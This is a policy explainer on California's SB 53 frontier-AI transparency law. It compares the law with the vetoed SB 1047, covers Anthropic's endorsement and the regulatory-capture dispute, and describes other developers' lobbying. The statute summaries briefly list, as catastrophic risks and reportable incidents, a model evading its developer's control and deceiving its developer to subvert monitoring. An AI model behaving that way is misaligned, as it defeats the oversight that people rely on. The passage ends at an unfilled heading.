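# How free-market analysts, investors and AI companies received California's SB 53

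## What does SB 53 require, and how does it differ from SB 1047?

Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law on catastrophic risk from the most powerful AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. Smaller companies that train equally large models have lighter duties. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote SB 53 after Newsom vetoed Wiener's stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. AI companies, trade associations, investors and free-market analysts took positions on SB 53, and many compared it with SB 1047.

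### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047 combined safety duties with legal liability. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to any "covered model", meaning one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered some expensive fine-tuned versions of these models, meaning versions trained further on new data.

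SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a model, to secure it against theft and misuse, write a safety and security protocol, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the training run, the model and every derivative the developer controlled. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable "critical harm", and keep records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests. Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from acts by a loosely supervised model that would be crimes if a person committed them, as well as other harms of similar gravity. The developer could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained.

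Several provisions of SB 1047 would have let outsiders check compliance. From January 2026, an independent auditor would have reviewed each developer every year, and a senior executive would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. Developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents to the Attorney General. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to cut them off.

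Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have sued for damages, punitive damages and court orders. If a violation caused death, injury, property loss or an imminent threat to public safety, the developer could also have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the model's training compute cost, or up to 30% for later violations. The bill covered models trained from scratch only if they cost more than $100 million to train, so the maximum penalty for a first violation involving such a model would have exceeded $10 million. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could have considered whether its safety protocol was inferior to those of developers with comparable models.

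SB 1047 passed the Assembly 48–16 on 28 August 2024 and the Senate 30–9 the next day, according to the California Chamber of Commerce's vote record (CalChamber, 2024). Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill determined which models to regulate. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and that it applied strict standards to even basic functions if a large model performed them.

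Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing. But he said any such law had to be based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

### "Trust but verify"

Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley to gather that evidence. Their Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), on 17 June 2025. The group took no position on any particular bill. It offered principles under the motto "trust but verify", holding that developers know their own models best and should disclose what they know, and that other people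 should be able to check it.

The case for disclosure rested partly on how little developers disclosed. Bommasani and colleagues cited the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which major developers averaged 31% for openness about how they mitigate risk and 15% for openness about their models' effects once in use. They proposed public disclosure, third-party evaluation, whistleblower protection, and a system for reporting adverse events that would start with a tightly defined set of harms. They stated that transparency often fails to produce accountability unless someone verifies what companies disclose.

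Bommasani and colleagues doubted every simple test for deciding which developers to regulate, the question that had troubled Newsom. They cautioned against generic thresholds based on company size because a small firm, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, can build a highly capable model. They also advised against relying on training compute alone, and thought it worked best as an easy first filter. SB 53 uses training compute to determine whether a developer is covered and revenue, a measure of company size, to determine how heavy its duties are.

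### Who is covered, and what counts as catastrophic

The enacted text, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes both the original training run and later fine-tuning or other material changes. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, such a model using that much computing power itself. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

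Nearly every duty in the act refers back to one definition. A catastrophic risk must be both foreseeable and material. It is the risk that a frontier model, through the way its developer builds, stores, uses or releases it, will contribute materially to a disaster of a certain size: over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage and losses above $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

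- give expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- act with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, where the conduct is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft (including theft by false pretense) if a human had committed it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The act excludes risks from information that people could find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, from the lawful activity of the federal government, and from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. It also does not count a fall in the value of shares as property damage. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice to individual users, or a hiring tool that discriminates, therefore falls well outside the law's scope.

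### The duties one by one

The most demanding requirement, which applies only to large frontier developers, is to write, implement, comply with and publish online a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the developer sets and tests the capability thresholds that indicate catastrophic risk, what mitigations it applies, and how it reviews both before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. It must also cover the use of outside assessors, recognised standards and industry best practice, incident response, internal governance, how the framework is updated, and security for unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. Finally, it must address risk from the developer's internal use of its models, including the chance that a model circumvents oversight.

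The statute sets no minimum standard on any of these topics. In its analysis of the final bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called the approach "very light-touch" and noted that developers need only explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. A separate provision makes the framework legally binding, so a large developer that breaks its own published commitments violates the law. The developer can change those commitments, but it must publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. It must also review the entire framework at least once a year.

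SB 53 requires frontier developers of any size to publish a transparency report whenever they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every report must give the developer's website, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Large frontier developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent of third-party involvement, and the other steps they took under their framework. A developer can include this information in the system card or model card that many companies already publish with a new model. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

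The act also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large frontier developers, the ban also covers statements about compliance with their framework. The act exempts statements made in good faith and with reasonable grounds.

Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event qualify:

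- unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

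Of the four kinds of incident that developers must report under SB 53, only deception by a model is reportable before it causes actual harm. If hackers stole a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would ordinarily have nothing to report. Under SB 1047, the developer would have had to report the theft within 72 hours if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Members of the public can also submit reports under SB 53, and from 1 January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary each year.

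Large frontier developers must also send the office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Like the incident reports, these summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public records law. The summary requirement is the only part of the act that gives the state regular information about unreleased models.

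The whistleblower provisions protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Frontier developers may not prevent these employees from telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or punish them for doing so. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates. In court, an employee must show that the disclosure contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees.

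Only the Attorney General can seek civil penalties, and only from large frontier developers. The penalties depend on the severity of the violation and can reach $1 million each. Frontier developers with lower revenue also have duties under the act but face no civil penalty for violating them, although their employees can still sue over retaliation.

The act also calls for a 14-member consortium to design CalCompute, a proposed public cloud computing cluster for research, and to report by 1 January 2027. This provision has no effect until the Legislature appropriates money. The act overrides city and county rules adopted from 2025 onward on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where federal law preempts it. The Office of Emergency Services may let developers follow federal incident-reporting rules instead of the state's if the federal rules are at least as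 strict.

Side by side, the two bills look like this:

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force since 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost, plus some fine-tuned versions | Above 10^26 operations |
| Role of company revenue | None | Full duties above $500 million, lighter duties below |
| Safety plan | Protocol in place before training, with a duty of reasonable care | Published framework that the developer must follow |
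| Release of a risky model | Prohibited if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No prohibition; transparency report at release |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Independent audits | Annual from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who work on critical-incident risk |
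| Top civil penalty for developers | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, for violations that cause harm or imminent danger; damages in addition | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
| Duties for cloud operators | Customer checks and a shutdown capability | None |
| Changes to the compute threshold | By state regulation, with approval from a new Board of Frontier Models | By the Legislature, on advice from the Department of Technology |
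| CalCompute | Included | Included |

### How the bill shrank in September 2025

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, and LegiScan's record of the bill, *CA SB53* (2025), shows that the Senate passed it 37–0 on 28 May. That vote is weak evidence of senators' views on the final law, because it came before the working group's report and before the Assembly rewrote the bill to follow it. The bill was stronger that summer than the law is now. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, one of the July amendments would have required annual third-party audits of whether developers were complying with their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow.

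The Assembly then amended the bill on 2 and 5 September. According to a California Legislature floor analysis, the second round created the Transparency in Frontier AI Act in its present form. When the bill came back to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection on 11 September, the committee listed the changes since July and attributed the narrowing to opponents' concerns. The changes removed the audits, raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. (Some summaries of the law still give the $10 million figure.) They also removed whistleblower protection for contractors, which the committee pointed out leaves auditors and outside red-teamers, the specialists who attack a model to find its weaknesses, unprotected.

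Less visible changes had a similar effect. The Attorney General lost the power to change by regulation which developers the law covers. Some types of incident now counted only if they caused actual harm, and risk assessments for internal models moved from public disclosures to the confidential summaries.

The bill departed furthest from the working group's advice when it dropped the audits. The working group had named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information-sharing as key instruments of transparency. The corresponding legislative finding in SB 53's preamble repeats that sentence almost word for word but omits third-party evaluations. Some verification remains, through whistleblowers, the ban on false statements and the Attorney General's power to sue, but all of it depends on someone inside a company speaking up or on an error that outsiders can see.

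The Assembly passed the amended bill 59–7 on 12 September, and the Senate agreed to the changes 29–8 on 13 September. The Senate vote was almost the same as its final vote on SB 1047, while the number of votes against in the Assembly was less than half what it had been for SB 1047.

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly one year after he vetoed SB 1047. The California Governor's Office, in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), presented the law as "commonsense guardrails" that would build public trust while innovation continued, and the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) called it a new baseline for transparency in frontier AI. SB 53 changed the burden on covered developers, but it still selects models by the amount of computation used to train them, the feature Newsom had criticised most in 2024, and it adds a revenue test. The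 Legislature conceded part of his point, acknowledging in its findings that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risk in future and may then need further legislation. The Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, with the first report due by 1 January 2027.

### Three firms under the law

A startup that builds a legal research tool by fine-tuning another company's frontier model with 10^23 operations would not be a frontier developer under SB 53. That definition depends on how much computing power the company itself has used or intends to use, and 10^23 operations is a thousandth of the threshold. This holds even though the finished product may well count as a frontier model, because the statute adds the original training run to any later fine-tuning. The startup would not have to produce a framework, a transparency report or incident reports.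 SB 1047 would not have covered it either, unless its fine-tuning had used at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

A second company has $40 million in revenue and a lot of investors' money. It spends $150 million training its own model with more than 10^26 operations, so it is a frontier developer. It must publish the short transparency report when it releases the model, and it must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger. It may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or retaliate against employees who disclose it, and it must tell the relevant staff about their rights. It needs no framework, does not have to send the state summaries of internal risk, and faces no civil penalty if it fails to publish the transparency report. If a parent company with $2 billion in revenue controlled it, however, the group's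 combined revenue would make it a large frontier developer. Under SB 1047, spending $150 million on training would have given this company the full set of duties regardless of its revenue.

The last company had $600 million in revenue the previous year and has also trained a model above 10^26 operations. It has the same duties as the second company, plus the framework, the risk summaries in its transparency reports, the regular confidential summaries on internal use and the anonymous channel for employees. If it breaks a commitment in its framework, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, about 0.17% of its annual revenue. If its training run used $200 million worth of computing power, a first violation that injured someone could have cost it $20 million in penalties under SB 1047, and a later one $60 million, plus damages.

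## Why did Anthropic endorse the bill?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025. It was the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. The Assembly had narrowed the bill three days earlier, so Anthropic was endorsing a lighter version that did not require outside audits. The final votes followed on 12 and 13 September. Anthropic did not say in its announcement whether it would have backed the stronger July version. It had been more hesitant about SB 1047, whose benefits it thought "likely" outweighed the costs, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024).

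Anthropic (2025) published its reasons in a blog post. It also sent the Legislature a similarly worded letter, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed in its analysis for the hearing on 11 September. The blog post includes three requests for the future that are missing from the printed letter. Anthropic warned that a threshold based on computing power might miss some powerful models, asked that developers give more detail about their tests and mitigations, and wanted regulators to be able to update the rules. Anthropic supported the narrowed bill, but its last two requests sought some of what lawmakers had removed on 5 September, when they simplified the required disclosures and ended the Attorney General's power to update the law's scope.

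### The argument from competition

Anthropic first pointed to what companies were already doing. It had a Responsible Scaling Policy, which publicly described how it evaluates and reduces risk as its models become more capable, and it released system cards describing its models' abilities and limits. It wrote that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar approaches, so the bill would mostly write existing practice into law. The Legislature made the same observation in the enacted bill's findings, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), but added that not every developer's reporting was consistent enough and sufficient to protect the public.

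As models grew more powerful, Anthropic argued, labs could face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes in order to compete, so it wanted a law on top of this voluntary practice. Testing a model and publishing the results takes staff time and may reveal weaknesses. A company that skips some of this work can release sooner, which puts pressure on its rivals to skip it too. If every large developer has to disclose, none of them can gain an advantage by stopping.

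A two-firm example illustrates the reasoning, with numbers chosen by the author, not Anthropic. Each firm starts with earnings of 10. Publishing in full costs a firm 2. If one firm cuts back on publishing while its rival publishes in full, it releases sooner and takes 3 from the rival. Each firm that cuts back also costs both firms 2, because customers trust the whole industry less.

| Author's illustration | Firm B publishes in full | Firm B cuts back |
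|---|---|---|
| Firm A publishes in full | A earns 8, B earns 8 | A earns 3, B earns 11 |
| Firm A cuts back | A earns 11, B earns 3 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

Firm A earns 3 more by cutting back, whatever firm B does. It earns 11 instead of 8 if B publishes, and 6 instead of 3 if B cuts back. Firm B faces the same choice, so both cut back and earn 6, although each would have earned 8 if both had published. Suppose a law adds an expected penalty of 4 for cutting back. By cutting back, firm A would then earn 7 instead of 8 if B publishes, and 2 instead of 3 if B cuts back, so publishing becomes the better choice for both firms. Any expected penalty above 3 would have this effect.

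By that test, SB 53's fines look too small to change behaviour on their own. In October 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company's revenue was running at $7 billion a year. At that rate, the maximum penalty of $1 million equals about 75 minutes of revenue, though a company could face penalties for several violations at once. A company that could release a model even a day earlier by skipping a report might therefore gain more than it lost in fines. The law can still change behaviour if companies care about other consequences, such as a public lawsuit by the Attorney General or the loss of cautious customers.

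SB 53 also sets no minimum standard for the safety measures in a developer's framework, so a developer can legally weaken them if it publishes and justifies the change. In July 2025 Anthropic had argued that a legal duty would ensure that companies could not withdraw their disclosures as models became more powerful. The law requires companies to keep publishing the documents but does much less to keep them detailed, which may be why Anthropic asked for more detailed requirements.

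The strength of the competitive pressure in 2025 is hard to judge. In its post, Anthropic named no company that had cut back, and wrote only about incentives that labs "could" face. Amodei told KQED that Anthropic had done its safety testing while remaining profitable and growing fast, and that other large companies could do the same. If that is right, disclosure had not hurt Anthropic's business much so far. The argument makes more sense as a prediction that companies will have more to lose by publishing test results as the tests uncover more dangerous abilities.

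### Why disclosure, and why in California

Anthropic preferred disclosure to technical rules because methods for testing AI models change quickly. It praised SB 53 for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" it saw in SB 1047. Amodei said in the KQED interview that SB 1047 had a good core idea, but that precise tests would have been too rigid and soon outdated. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), published with its compliance plan, repeats the point and welcomes the flexibility the law leaves to developers. The drawback of this flexibility is that a company can run weak tests, describe them accurately and still comply.

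Anthropic would have preferred a federal law on frontier AI safety, but it wrote that AI would keep advancing whether or not Congress agreed on one. Amodei had already called for federal transparency rules in a New York Times essay on 5 June 2025, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. He wanted them instead of a proposed ten-year freeze on state regulation of AI. The Senate rejected the freeze 99–1, so states remained free to act, but there was still no federal standard.

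### Anthropic's own proposal

Two months before it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic had published its own outline for a transparency law. It meant the terms in Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) to work at the federal, state or international level. They resemble SB 53 closely, with some differences in who is covered and what companies must report:

| | Anthropic's outline, July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
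|---|---|---|
| Company size | Examples: about $100 million in annual revenue, or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending | Full duties above $500 million in revenue, lighter duties below |
| Models | The most capable, judged by computing power, cost and test performance as well as company finances | Above 10^26 operations |
| Safety plan | Public, covering weapons of mass destruction and harm from misaligned autonomous models | Public, covering these weapons, serious unsupervised conduct such as cyberattacks, and loss of control |
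| Compliance with the plan | Company certifies that it complies | Company must comply, but need not certify it |
| Document at release | System card | Transparency report, which can be part of a system card |
| False statements | Illegal to lie about compliance | Illegal to mislead about compliance or catastrophic risk |
| Whistleblowers | Existing protections, which would apply because lying is illegal | New protections and an anonymous channel |
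| Incident reports to government | None listed | Within 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger |
| Reports on internal use | None listed | Regular confidential summaries to the state |

Anthropic had publicly asked for the main duties in SB 53, though the law goes further on incidents, whistleblowers and internal use. Anthropic had wanted to concentrate enforcement on deliberate misconduct, whereas SB 53 also penalises a large developer that fails to publish a required document or follow its own framework.

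Anthropic's suggested thresholds would have covered more companies. Its revenue example of $100 million matched the figure in the July version of SB 53. The spending test matters more for the debate about competition, because a new lab with almost no revenue could have faced the full duties under Anthropic's outline if it spent $1 billion a year on research. Under SB 53, the same lab has only the lighter duties and faces no civil penalties.

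### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a firm or industry shapes regulation for its own benefit, often at the expense of smaller rivals. Amodei had anticipated the accusation. On the day of the endorsement, he told KQED that Anthropic did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition".

Five weeks later, on 14 October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", accused Anthropic on X of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also held the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks was responding to Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, who had just shared an essay about his fears about where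 AI was heading.

The White House and Anthropic had already clashed over state laws. The White House had supported the ten-year freeze, which Anthropic had called "too blunt", according to Axios' *New AI battle* (2025). Axios also questioned both sides' consistency, noting that Sacks came from Silicon Valley money and that Anthropic was spending billions to advance the technology it said it feared. Neither point shows whether SB 53 favours Anthropic.

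Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. He said the company had backed SB 53 only because federal lawmakers had not made progress, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He compared the law to labels on food, medicine and aircraft, and argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could benefit the whole industry. He hoped early openness would prevent the kind of restrictive reaction that he believed had held back nuclear power.

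A week after Sacks's post, Amodei (2025) published a longer reply, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, and said Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He added that harming startups would make no sense for Anthropic because it had tens of thousands of them as customers.

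Both of Amodei's points need qualifying. The law exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue only from its heaviest duties, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model still has the lighter duties. Amodei made the same overstatement in August 2026, when he wrote that SB 53 and SB 1047 "completely exempt" companies below certain levels of revenue or training, according to a copy of his post archived by The Code. His point about customers applies to most startups, which build products on models like Claude, and Anthropic benefits when they do well. But a startup that trains its own frontier model is a competitor, and Anthropic has much less interest in its success.

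### What the law costs Anthropic, its rivals and startups

If SB 53 were a successful case of regulatory capture, it should cost Anthropic less than it costs its competitors. Dollar figures are little help in testing this. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, a post by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls estimates of AI compliance costs "notoriously unreliable". The text of the law is a better guide to who has to do additional work.

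For Anthropic, the extra work is modest. Its system cards can serve as transparency reports if they include the required information, and its Responsible Scaling Policy already covered much of what a framework must contain. The new tasks include incident reports, regular summaries on internal use, and a channel for employees to report concerns anonymously. The company must normally share those concerns with its officers and directors every quarter. The bill's sponsors made a similar argument about large developers in general. In a letter quoted in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), they called the requirements minimal compared with what companies were already doing voluntarily.

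Anthropic also took on a legal risk. SB 53 makes a large developer's framework binding, so a company with many specific commitments has more ways to break the law than one with a short, vague framework. A company trying to burden its rivals would be unlikely to choose a rule that is hardest on the companies that make the most commitments. Anthropic could reduce this risk by making its commitments vaguer, but it would have to publish the change and explain it.

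For rivals of similar size, the amount of extra work depends on what they were already doing. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks, so they faced roughly the same additional work as Anthropic. A large developer that had published little would have to write a framework, summarise its risk assessments for each release and set up the internal channel. It would lose the advantage over Anthropic of not doing this work, which is what Anthropic meant by a "level playing field". Sacks has a point that Anthropic had a commercial interest in the law. But the rivals that lost this advantage were also large developers, and because the law set no minimum standard, even one starting from nothing could comply with little work.

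Company size also matters, because much of the paperwork costs about the same for any company. If full compliance took ten employees at $400,000 each (again the author's illustration), the annual cost of $4 million would be about 0.06% of revenue for a company earning $7 billion and 0.7% for one earning $600 million. The smaller company's burden would still be light, but more than ten times as large relative to revenue. Google and Microsoft would likewise have a lighter relative burden than Anthropic, because their revenues were far larger.

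Startups that build on other companies' models have no duties under SB 53, as long as their own training stays below the threshold of 10^26 operations. Few young companies could reach it. The explainer *SB 53 FAQs*, written about an earlier version of the bill, put the cost of a training run that size in the high tens of millions of dollars. At the time, only OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, were publicly known to have trained models above the threshold. More startups will cross it as computing gets cheaper, but they will have only the lighter duties unless their revenue is high enough to trigger the full ones.

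SB 53 is therefore a poor example of a law that protects a large company from startups. But Sacks objected to state regulation in general. By opposing the ten-year freeze, Anthropic helped preserve the states' power to pass other AI laws, including ones that might burden small companies far more than SB 53 does. Amodei answered that the freeze would have blocked all state action without setting a federal rule. Someone who expects most state AI laws to be harmful could reasonably find that answer inadequate, even if SB 53 itself does startups little harm.

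### The dispute in 2026

Anthropic soon asked for much more than SB 53 requires. In its Advanced AI Framework of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that transparency alone was "not sufficient" and that self-assessment was not enough. It proposed regular reviews by independent evaluators, penalties that rise with a company's global revenue, and some way for governments to block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. It also wanted companies to report any theft of a covered model's weights, whereas SB 53 requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury.

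The framework would cover developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold, if they earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* listed only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta as companies that would qualify. As in July 2025, the spending test could cover a well-funded newcomer before it had much revenue, though a company spending that much on research is quite unlike the startups Sacks said he was defending.

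By August 2026 Sacks had left his post as AI czar, but he repeated his charge of regulatory capture on the podcast he co-hosts. Amodei replied on X that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Sacks answered that a regulatory agency would become a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers, where models would wait for approval. Kahn (2026), who reported the exchange in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, largely sided with Amodei. He accepted that large firms find it easier to comply with regulation, but pointed out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. The comparison is not very reassuring for frontier AI, where the cost of training already limits the field to a handful of companies.

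SB 53 has no approval step, so models do not have to queue for approval. The June 2026 proposal comes closer to what Sacks described. Under one of its options, an agency could block a developer that violated the rules from releasing more models until it fixed the violation, and could decide which evaluators were qualified. These powers are easier to capture than a duty to publish, because a company with influence over the agency could benefit from its decisions about rivals. Anthropic suggested safeguards that included making the agency go to court to impose remedies, limiting it to a list of specific violations, and requiring it to hold equally capable models to the same standards.

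## What did OpenAI, Meta, Google and other developers do instead?

Anthropic was the only frontier developer to take a formal position on SB 53. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the hearing on 11 September, lists the bill's registered supporters and opponents. OpenAI, Meta, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI are on neither list. However, a company can lobby on a California bill without registering a position, so the lists do not show what these six did in private.

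News reports described the two most visible companies in conflicting ways. GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* counted Meta and OpenAI among the "most vocal opponents" of the bill. A news report that the blogger meetrajeshwar (2025), in *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law*, reposted said that neither company had publicly opposed it. GovTech also pointed to industry money in super PACs, which are political groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections. Such spending concerns many bills and candidates at once, so it is poor evidence of a company's position on SB 53. The picture is clearer with formal positions, public statements and private lobbying in separate columns:

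| | Registered position | Public statements before signing | Reported private lobbying on SB 53 | Public statements after signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None | Published a letter asking California to accept other agreements as compliance | Gave comments on "harmonization", by its own account | Pleased with the path towards federal harmonisation |
| Meta | None | A step towards balanced regulation, with room for improvement | No specific request known | "A positive step" |
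| Google, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI | None | None known | No specific request known | None known |

### Google, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

These four companies appear to have taken no public position on SB 53, before or after Newsom signed it. Google and Microsoft were more open about SB 1047 in 2024, when they and Meta sent lawmakers lengthy letters about the bill, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024). xAI's silence is notable because the company was known to have trained a model above SB 53's computing threshold.

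Large developers had less reason to oppose the narrowed bill because several of them already published most of what it required. Trade associations also objected on the industry's behalf. Google, Apple and Amazon help fund one of the registered opponents, Chamber of Progress, according to Tech Policy Press' *Inside the lobbying frenzy over California's AI companion bills*. Companies don't necessarily endorse every position of an association they fund, but they can benefit from its opposition to a bill without publicly opposing the bill themselves.

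Google used a similar method that year against AB 566, a privacy bill affecting web browsers. It took no official position but organised opposition behind the scenes, as The Markup's *Google wasn't against this privacy bill officially* (2025) reported. No comparable account of Google's conduct on SB 53 appears to exist, so the AB 566 case shows only that Google's silence is not evidence of neutrality.

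California's lobbying disclosures give little information about how these companies lobbied on SB 53. Companies must report how much they spend and list the bills they lobby on, but they do not have to divide the spending by bill or say whether they wanted to defeat a bill, amend it or help it pass. Daily Journal's *Tech lobbying surge may signal momentum for AI rules* put Google's spending in Sacramento in 2025 at more than $3 million and Meta's at nearly $5 million, with big jumps in the second half of the year. Both companies listed AB 1064, a bill to protect children from AI companions, which Newsom vetoed. The Legislature was considering SB 53 in the same months, so the totals do not show how much of the increase, if any, went towards it.

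Lobbying in New York is the clearest sign that Google and Meta cared about laws like SB 53. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, concentrated their lobbying there on bills like the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). The RAISE Act resembles SB 53, but the version that New York's legislature passed in 2025 had higher penalties and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

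### Meta's cautious approval

Meta said a little more than Google. Before the signing, its spokesperson Jim Cullinan told TechCrunch that Meta supported regulation that balances guardrails with innovation, and he called SB 53 "a step in that direction" that could still be improved (*Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*). After the signing, another spokesperson, Christopher Sgro, called the law "a positive step in that direction" and said Meta looked forward to working with lawmakers (Fortune, 2025).

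In public, at least, Meta accepted the bill without asking anyone to vote for it. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* goes too far in using Meta's second statement as evidence that other developers "got behind" Wiener's effort this time. Meta had not registered its support, and its praise came after the signing, too late to help the bill pass. GovTech's description of Meta as a vocal opponent does not fit Cullinan's statement.

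### Pressure in private

Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, published in early September 2025, said that industry critics were now making their case mostly in Wiener's office and much less in opinion articles. They complained of needless paperwork, exposure of trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. The article did not separate the developers' complaints from those of investors and trade associations.

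Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a nonprofit that co-sponsored SB 53, said AI companies had pressed Wiener's team over the whistleblower provisions, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*. The companies wanted Wiener's staff to consider the economic and public-relations harm the law could cause if it protected insiders who revealed proprietary information. Gandhi's account makes it plausible that developers helped get contractors removed from those protections in September, but trade associations also objected to the whistleblower provisions.

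Wiener also appealed directly to the major developers about his narrower bill, according to the report that meetrajeshwar reposted, and worked with Newsom's office. Encode said the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. With so many people involved, it is hard to trace any of the September cuts to a particular developer.

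### OpenAI's letter to Newsom

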